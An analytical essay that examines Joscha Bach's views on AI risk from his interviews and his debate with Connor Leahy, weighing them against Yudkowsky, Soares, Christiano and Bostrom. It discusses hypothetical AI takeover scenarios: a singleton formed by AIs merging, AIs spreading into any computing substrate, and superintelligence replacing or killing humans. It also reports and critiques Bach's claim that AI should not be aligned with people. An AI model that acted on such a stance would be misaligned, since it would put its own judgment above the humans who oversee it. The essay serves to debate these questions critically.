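"I don't think that life on earth is about humans," Bach told Fridman in 2023. He likes "Eliezer and his friends", but he doesn't think it is about them either. He would rather ask what the longest possible game is. A cancer plays a shorter game than the body it lives in, so it usually grows until both die. For Bach, the longest game is to keep entropy at bay for as long as possible while doing interesting things.

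Holding off entropy can't be enough to make something valuable, because bacteria have done it for billions of years and a factory that repaired itself could do it too. Bach needs the words "interesting" and "conscious" to explain why anyone should care. But people are conscious, and Bach says he cares about other conscious agents. By his own standard, the deaths of eight billion people would be an enormous loss, even if something magnificent came afterwards.

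Bach doesn't always take the long view. When Fridman asked how much it would worry him if an AI killed humans, he said there was no single answer. He said most of his life is about being a human and a parent, and sometimes he is "an agent of consciousness on earth". When Trazzi asked whether he would let his wife and children die so that a thousand AGIs could live, Bach replied with a story about bacteria. But when Trazzi offered him $10 to let someone kill his dog, with everyone's memory of the dog erased, he said no. That answer is hard to explain if a creature matters only for what it adds to the planet's complexity.

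How the replacement happens also matters. Bach told Trazzi that in the best case we gradually evolve into something we don't care about any more. Nobody has to be killed for that, and many people might accept it, as they accept that their distant descendants will be strange to them. Yudkowsky, however, is warning about an AI that kills the people alive now. Bach's argument makes the gradual change easier to accept, but it does very little to excuse the killing.

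Bach's main complaint about Yudkowsky is that he is "marrying himself to a very narrow human aesthetic". Soares had answered this kind of complaint two months earlier in a post, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). He wrote that he would count it as a win if weird artificial or alien minds filled the future and had fun in ways he could barely understand. But he doesn't expect this, because caring about whether other minds are having fun is something that humans happen to do, and an AI won't do it merely because it is intelligent. He expects that the AIs we are on course to build would leave a universe with little in it that anyone, human or otherwise, could enjoy.

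If Soares is right, you can agree with Bach that humans are not what matters most and still want to stop AI. Even Bach said no when Trazzi asked whether we would get AIs that make the right decisions by default, and added that we would first get "stupid AI". So it could be a sin to prevent the AI Bach hopes for, but not the AI Soares expects. They disagree mostly about how likely each kind is.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano takes a position between them in *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018). He calls an AI a "good successor" if it would be good to hand the world over to it even though it doesn't want what we want. An AI can deserve kindness without meeting that standard. Christiano thinks good successors may be possible, and sees some reason to be generous to minds that would have been generous to us if our places had been reversed.

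Christiano also distrusts the idea that AIs are our children. He says it would be just as accurate to compare them to the companies we create, and to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through space in pursuit of some odd version of profit. His point is that neither comparison is very good, and that it takes actual work to find out which AIs would be good successors.

Bach relies on the first of these comparisons. He tweeted that he doesn't want to die but wants "our mind children to live even more". Shapira's opponent thinks there is a 30% chance that superintelligence will supersede humanity, and is fine with that outcome. Christiano would ask them both which superintelligence they have in mind.

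### Should the fungi have objected?

Bach thinks people who want to slow down AI are foolish, and his favourite comparison is with fungi. He asked Fridman to imagine that when photosynthesis appeared, the fungi had decided to slow it down and regulate it because it might displace them all. Without photosynthesis, there would be no animals or people.

In fact, the Great Oxidation Event, when oxygen first built up in the atmosphere, began about 2.4 billion years ago, long before plants existed. Cyanobacteria produced the oxygen, which poisoned some other microbes. Some of those microbes' descendants survive in mud and other places that oxygen doesn't reach. Fungi came much later. Most of them need oxygen, and they feed largely on what photosynthesis has made, so they benefited from the change.

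Bach told Trazzi a version that avoids this mistake, in which the worried creature is an early microbe. He pointed out that some of the old forms of life still live around vents on the sea floor. Trazzi liked the story but objected to the odds. If the microbe had a 10% chance of turning into something wonderful and a 90% chance of killing everyone, he said, it would not press the button. Bach moved on to the forests in *The Lord of the Rings* and never answered the objection.

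Trazzi's objection is good. We know photosynthesis worked out because we are among the things it led to. Nobody could have known that in advance, and animals took well over a billion years to appear. Microbes also have little to lose, as far as anyone can tell, whereas people have plans and children.

The argument also proves too much. An asteroid wiped out most of the dinosaurs and made room for mammals, an example Bach uses himself. But if astronomers found another one heading for Earth, we should try to deflect it, however interesting the animals that might evolve afterwards. Bach also seems to mind when humans displace other species. He told Trazzi that becoming a technological species is "probably disastrous" from the perspective of life on Earth, because for most other species we are like an asteroid.

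### "You die, Joscha"

Six weeks before the third Fridman episode came out, Bach defended much the same views in a debate with Connor Leahy, who shares Yudkowsky's fears. Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) published the hour-and-a-half debate on 19 June 2023. Leahy co-founded EleutherAI, a group that built openly available language models. According to the Modern CTO Podcast, he also founded the AI safety company Conjecture and led it until 2026.

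MLST's *Joscha Bach and Connor Leahy on AI risk* (2023) summarises Bach's argument that nobody can control AI worldwide and that regulation won't stop its progress. He also argued that individuals work out their own values, so there is no single set of "human values" to write down and build into a machine. He thought that people and AGI could live together if they developed a shared purpose. In the debate itself, MLST's *Joscha Bach and Connor Leahy* (2023), he called AGI one of the most exciting developments in the history of philosophy and science.

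Leahy's starting point was much simpler. "I don't want my mom to die," he said. "I don't want to die." He didn't want Bach to die either. He said he cared about his friends and family having a great time, not about the unfolding of thermodynamic processes, which is roughly how Bach's talk of entropy sounded to him.

The two agreed on more than this suggests. Leahy also thinks that "by default, humanity ends in ruin", because a species that can't coordinate can't protect what it values. He said it would be awesome to live side by side with a nice AGI, but that we won't get there by default. Bach saw a process that people can hardly steer, but Leahy thought they had more control and should use it. If they had none, he said, they should spend time with their families until it's over. Leahy had the same fear two years later. In The Great Simplification's *TGS 184 Connor Leahy Transcript* (2025),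 he said that if a more intelligent species wanted our resources, he expected it to win.

Leahy granted that it would be good if everyone had a fully aligned AGI in their pocket. But he said someone has to work out how to build it, and "if you don't do that, you die, Joscha, you die."

Trazzi felt Bach had never really replied to this, so he read it to him. Bach said he expects to die within the next 30 years or so anyway, and that he is certain to die without AGI but might not with it. This could be a reason for an old person to take the gamble, but it is a bad reason to make a child take it, and Leahy was talking about everyone.

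The rest of Bach's reply was better, and it conceded a lot. He agreed that good AGI won't happen by magic and somebody has to build it. He said that plenty of people already worry about AI but too few work on how an AI could come to share purposes with us, which he called the most important AI safety research in the world. Leahy could agree with nearly all of that and still ask what happens if someone builds AGI before the research is finished.

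Bach also thought Leahy was confused about morality. He told Trazzi that you can't conclude murder is good from the fact that people commit it, but that stating a preference doesn't justify an action either, as in "I steal because I like chocolate." Preferences can change, and sometimes they should. A parent who hates going to the dentist still has to take the children, and learns to want to. Bach thinks our values should come from understanding what is possible and what our choices will lead to.

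Bach is right that a preference alone doesn't settle an argument. But the parent takes the child to the dentist because they care about the child's teeth, so one concern outweighs another. Facts about dentistry wouldn't persuade someone who didn't care about the child. Similarly, facts about entropy can help us play a long game, but they can't show that a longer game is better than a shorter one with the people we love in it. So Bach, like Leahy, has to start from something he cares about.

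Trazzi also thought that Bach had misread Leahy. In Trazzi's reading, Leahy meant that if a moral theory tells you to sacrifice your mother, you should look for another theory, not that only his mother matters. Bach answered that he too must make way for his children some day, and that his parents are content to do the same, though people who make way for their children expect the children to survive.

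Trazzi pointed out that Bach's values in daily life look a lot like Leahy's. Bach tries to be good to his friends and family and to keep going until his kids have left home. Bach agreed, but added that he has been a vegetarian since he was 14 because he doesn't want cows to suffer, even though cows don't care whether he suffers. Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that a superintelligence would have similar concern for us.

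## Would a superintelligence live alongside people, and could it be stopped?

Bach expects people to share the planet with minds much smarter than their own, and by 2023 he thought that nobody could prevent it. AI had been a smaller part of his fears earlier. On his podcast in 2020, Lex Fridman asked Bach to bet on how humanity might destroy itself, suggesting nuclear weapons, genetic manipulation and AI among other possibilities. Bach replied that nobody would be around to collect on the bet, and talked about the climate. Later he suggested that AI might help societies govern themselves if they got the incentives right.

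In 2021 Bach worried mainly about careless people. Fridman asked whether he would trust a program to plan the bombing of terrorists in a city. Bach answered that officials already use automatic criteria to put people on kill lists they can't get off, and that a spreadsheet is enough to do this. He was optimistic about AI that pursues the goals people give it, as long as those people have the right incentives. Yudkowsky warns about AI with goals that nobody gave it, which Bach discussed at length only in 2023.

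### One mind everywhere

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2023, Bach said that an AI that fully understood how it works would also understand how computation works in nature, so it would not have to stay on silicon chips. It could move into any environment that can compute, including forests, human bodies and brains, and merge with the minds it found there. Eventually, almost every grain of sand might take part in one planetary mind. People would still notice themselves as separate observers, but they could no longer shut out the rest. Bach called this "just a vague possibility".

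Slow signals in plants are a bigger obstacle to an AI joining life on Earth than the planet's size. Bach mentioned that a signal takes a few hundred milliseconds to cross the human cortex, and light in an optical fibre can get halfway around the Earth in about 100. But in 2020 he put the speed of signals in plants at a few millimetres per second, so an AI would gain very little computing power by moving into a forest. An AI able to join existing life could probably also replace it, and it might gain more computing power by cutting the trees down and building data centres and solar panels.

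Bach doubts this will happen. He says agents survive by building complexity and that AI will have to do the same, so he expects life on Earth to become "way more interesting". But a planet covered in factories could be very complex and still have no room for anything that lives here now.

He also expects a singleton, meaning a single agent that ends up in control of the world. His reason is that AIs, unlike people, don't have separate bodies. When two of them met, he thinks, they would agree to merge on the condition that the result was at least as good as the better of the two. If V measures how good an agent is, the rule is

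V(merged) ≥ max(V(A), V(B)).

This works well if both agents use the same V. Two chess programs designed to win can pool their information and test whether the merged program wins more games. But if one AI wants forests and the other wants data centres, they would score the merged agent differently, and Bach doesn't say whose score counts. If both have to agree, the stronger one can dictate terms. An AI with a 99% chance of winning a fight has little reason to accept much less than 99% of what it wants, unless the fight itself would use up or destroy much of what it wants.

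Fridman compared the rule to Genghis Khan's "join us or die". Bach replied that Genghis Khan was slightly worse, since he mostly offered death, and that this was what people should really worry about.

It isn't clear that people would get an offer. Bach's rule covers "every mature agent", and in the same conversation he said that as a species we are children. In his description of joining, a system could be so empathetic that a person's mind gradually spreads into it, and the person might hardly miss the old body. Fridman asked whether he would press a button that did this to him and ended his present sense of identity. Bach said he would, apart from his responsibilities to his family and friends, which were "negotiable to some degree". Many people would refuse, and he didn't say what would happen to them.

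### Would rival AIs protect us from one another?

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a partly tongue-in-cheek movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible. As Bach understands it, its supporters expect many AIs to compete and keep one another in check, as companies do. He told one of its main thinkers that he found this position very beautiful but suspected it was wrong.

He explained his doubt with a joke about two monsters from debates on AI safety. The paperclip maximizer is an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips because it was built to do so. Roko's basilisk is an imaginary AI that would punish everyone who hadn't helped create it. In the joke, the two fight each other forever while people enjoy free paperclips and a beautiful afterlife. The basilisk doesn't frighten Bach, because once it existed it would have no reason to carry out its threat.

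If AIs can merge as easily as Bach thinks, they have no reason to remain rivals. They could also cooperate without merging, as companies do when they form a cartel. Even a lasting rivalry might not protect bystanders. The United States and the Soviet Union kept each other in check for four decades, while millions of people died in wars that one or both of them fought or armed.

Bach grew up in East Germany believing that corporations were evil, but later found many of them surprisingly benevolent. He thinks one reason is that people still largely control them and want a world that people can live in. He was making a different point, but this reason doesn't apply to AIs that run themselves.

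### Can you build love into a machine?

Developers adjust a language model's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they reward the answers that people prefer. Bach doesn't think this can fix the values of an AI that can rewrite its own code. Such an AI could become whatever it chose, so people would have to give it a reason to want them around.

Bach's remedy is an AI that shares purposes with us. It would have to be conscious to relate to the way we exist, and it would have to care about something larger than itself. He contrasts this with a "transactional" relationship, in which each side cooperates only for what it gets in return. He wants researchers to work out "how to formalize love" and build it into machines. His idea of love, which he already held in 2020, comes from the medieval philosopher Thomas Aquinas. To love someone, on this account,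 is to see in them something more important than your own interests and to serve it together.

The point about rewriting code is weaker than it looks. If someone offered you a pill that would make you stop loving your children, you probably wouldn't take it, because you love them now. An AI would have the same kind of reason to keep good values, and just as much reason to keep slightly wrong ones. So the ability to change its values makes the values it starts with more important.

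Consciousness might help an AI understand what people feel without making it kind, since a torturer also knows that his victim is in pain. Shared purpose doesn't guarantee kindness either, as Bach himself noticed. In 2021, after Fridman praised love as a guide for society, Bach said he thought German fascism was driven by a very selective love. He also suspected that our ancestors' ability to serve a common cause had helped them wipe out other groups of humans. Love of this kind protects the people it includes, so we need to know whether an AI's love would include us.

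### Why would the longest game include humans?

Bach thinks a wise AI would hold off entropy for as long as it could. He made this most explicit in a summer 2023 interview with Michaël Trazzi for The Inside View. He said AI should align itself with the best thing that any conscious agent could serve, which he calls God. It should not be aligned with people, he said, because they are transient, egotistical and stupid, and he even called them paperclip maximizers. Bach thinks people and machines can each discover for themselves what to serve, and that those who do are natural allies.

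The philosopher Nick Bostrom disagrees. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, a claim he called the orthogonality thesis. Intelligence helps you find out what is true and how to get what you want, but it doesn't follow that all intelligent minds will want the same thing.

One of Bach's own examples fits Bostrom's view better than Bach's. He told Fridman about monks who burned themselves to death over China's occupation of Tibet. He suspects that they could control their physical pain and that they burned themselves because of what they had chosen to identify with. If he is right, even people with extraordinary control over their own minds have to choose what to serve, and these monks chose something that shortened their lives.

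Surviving for a long time is also useful for nearly every goal. A paperclip maximizer has to survive, fight decay and build complicated factories to make many paperclips. So an AI could plan very far ahead and still never do anything Bach would find interesting.

Bach's comparison with cancer, which usually dies with its host, has a similar gap. He mentioned an exception, the infectious cancers that have devastated Tasmanian devils. These spread from one animal to another, so they can outlive any one host. One cancer in dogs has spread this way for thousands of years. An AI that can move into anything that computes, as Bach predicts, would be more like these infectious cancers.

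In 2020 Bach gave a better reason why a powerful creature might look after a weaker one. He suggested that lions need large brains partly because they have to manage their supply of antelopes. An early superintelligence would similarly depend on people, who run the power stations and make the chips. This would protect us only until robots could do the work. After that, our safety would depend on the AI caring about us for our own sake.

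The player of the longest game is also not guaranteed to win. Bach said in 2020 that living things lose to fire when they compete with it directly, because fire uses up the energy faster than they can. Similarly, a patient AI might lose to a reckless one that grabbed the resources first.

Fridman asked Bach how many of the possible futures he would be happy with, since some might be bad for all life on Earth and not only for humans. Bach said there was "no single answer" and that it depended on his perspective, then told the story about fungi objecting to photosynthesis. Photosynthesis turned out well for life, so the story doesn't address the bad futures Fridman asked about. Bach was a little clearer with Trazzi, calling it "extremely unlikely" that we would wipe out life and leave nothing behind. He also said that an AI might deliberately destroy humanity but probably wouldn't. He gave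 no numbers for either.

### Who worries about what

Bach also used his stages of mental development to sort people's worries about AI:

- People at the third stage, who take their opinions from their group, worry that AI will have the wrong opinions, such as racist ones.
- People at the fourth stage, who reason for themselves, worry that it will have the wrong goal and turn them into paperclips.
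- People at the fifth stage, who choose their own identity, worry that it won't become enlightened fast enough.

Bach thinks nerds care less about bias because they expect an AI to work out the truth eventually. But an accurate program can still be unfair. If a company has spent years turning down good female applicants, a program that predicts its decisions perfectly will turn them down too.

The scheme may describe who tends to worry about what, but it doesn't show whether any of the worries are justified. A passenger's fear of flying may come from something in their childhood, but you would still have to inspect the engine to find out if the plane is safe. Since Bach doesn't rank the later stages above the earlier ones, he can't dismiss Yudkowsky's worry by placing it at stage four. The fifth worry is also much like the fourth. An AI that never becomes enlightened in Bach's sense is dangerous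 because it may not share our purposes, which is roughly what Yudkowsky means by the wrong goal.

### Could anyone stop it?

Bach told Fridman that AI is "probably something that we cannot stop from happening", and that a joint effort to stop it would be as hard as stopping carbon dioxide emissions together. He told Trazzi that AI is too useful to stop and that every major power will fear another developing it first. He sees the same pattern in nuclear weapons. The countries that already had them kept others from getting them, and Ukraine, which gave up the ones on its territory, was later invaded.

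This is partly right, since no treaty has got rid of nuclear weapons. But in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and more than 60 years later nine do. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Trazzi was asking for a slowdown, and governments have greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons.

Bach asked Trazzi, "Whenever does anything get better when you delay it?" He argued that slowing down cars or the internet would only have made them arrive later and worse, because people learn to regulate a technology by dealing with the problems it actually causes. Trazzi offered the Cuban missile crisis as an example, but Bach said nobody had wanted that war, so nobody had delayed it.

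Thalidomide is a better example. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), held up the drug's approval and asked for more data. While she waited, doctors in other countries found that it caused severe birth defects. The drug harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide but very few in the United States. Learning from mistakes works for cars because a crash leaves plenty of people to learn from it, but Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence might not.

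The comparison with carbon is useful. Bach explained in 2020 why good intentions don't cut emissions. If he decides not to fly, the plane takes off anyway, and he doesn't get where he wanted to go. His solution was a government that makes flying more expensive for everyone. With AI, governments have fewer places to watch, because billions of people burn fuel but only a few companies can train the most advanced AIs, and those companies depend on a handful of chip manufacturers.

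The incentives are also different. Someone who burns coal gets the heat and leaves most of the damage to others. If Yudkowsky is right, whoever wins the race to superintelligence dies along with everyone else, so no one should want to win. Countries race because they think they could control what they build. If they stopped believing this, a treaty would be much easier to reach than one on carbon.

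Bach's strongest objection to a ban is technical. He told Trazzi that the language models of 2023 might already be enough if somebody combined a hundred copies in the right way, so a real ban would have to roll back existing technology and perhaps outlaw the more powerful chips. He also thinks today's methods are very wasteful. If governments restricted large models, researchers might look for more efficient ones, which would be harder to detect.

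This objection is also a problem for his own remedy, AI that loves us. He told Trazzi that "you and me" can make sure that the AI we build is safe, but probably not that all AI on the planet is. Even if Bach's institute built a loving AI, another group might finish a blindly obedient golem first, so he has a reason to want the others to slow down.

Bach gave Fridman another reason not to dwell on doom. Yudkowsky had advised young people to prepare for a short life, and Bach replied that you should always bet on the futures in which you are still alive, because you can't win the other bets. This is sensible advice about whether to save for a pension, but it is a poor guide to safety, because people take precautions such as buying a smoke alarm only because a disaster might happen.

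### Licences and open models

Bach was more worried about who would be allowed to build AI. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2023 that OpenAI might persuade the US government to set up an approval process for language models like the FDA's for drugs. Approval could cost many millions of dollars, and "a small group of kids" could then no longer build their own model. He didn't want to make open source compulsory, because he thinks large designs come out better when one organisation is in charge, and he finds the Linux desktop ugly. But he called it vital that people have systems that they control themselves and that can compete with the big companies' systems.

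A licence doesn't have to shut out small developers. The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those trained with more than about 10²⁵ calculations. Training at that scale costs millions of dollars, far beyond the reach of a few kids with a laptop. However, if better methods make dangerous models cheaper to train, regulators will have to lower the threshold, and the strictest duties will eventually apply to those kids too.

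Fridman asked whether Bach was concerned that Meta was giving its models away. Bach said not very much, because language models were "not very dangerous yet". He agreed that "yet" was an important word, and said that somebody might still turn such models into AGI. People can keep copies of a published model for good, so anyone who releases one has to be right about what others will be able to do with it years later.
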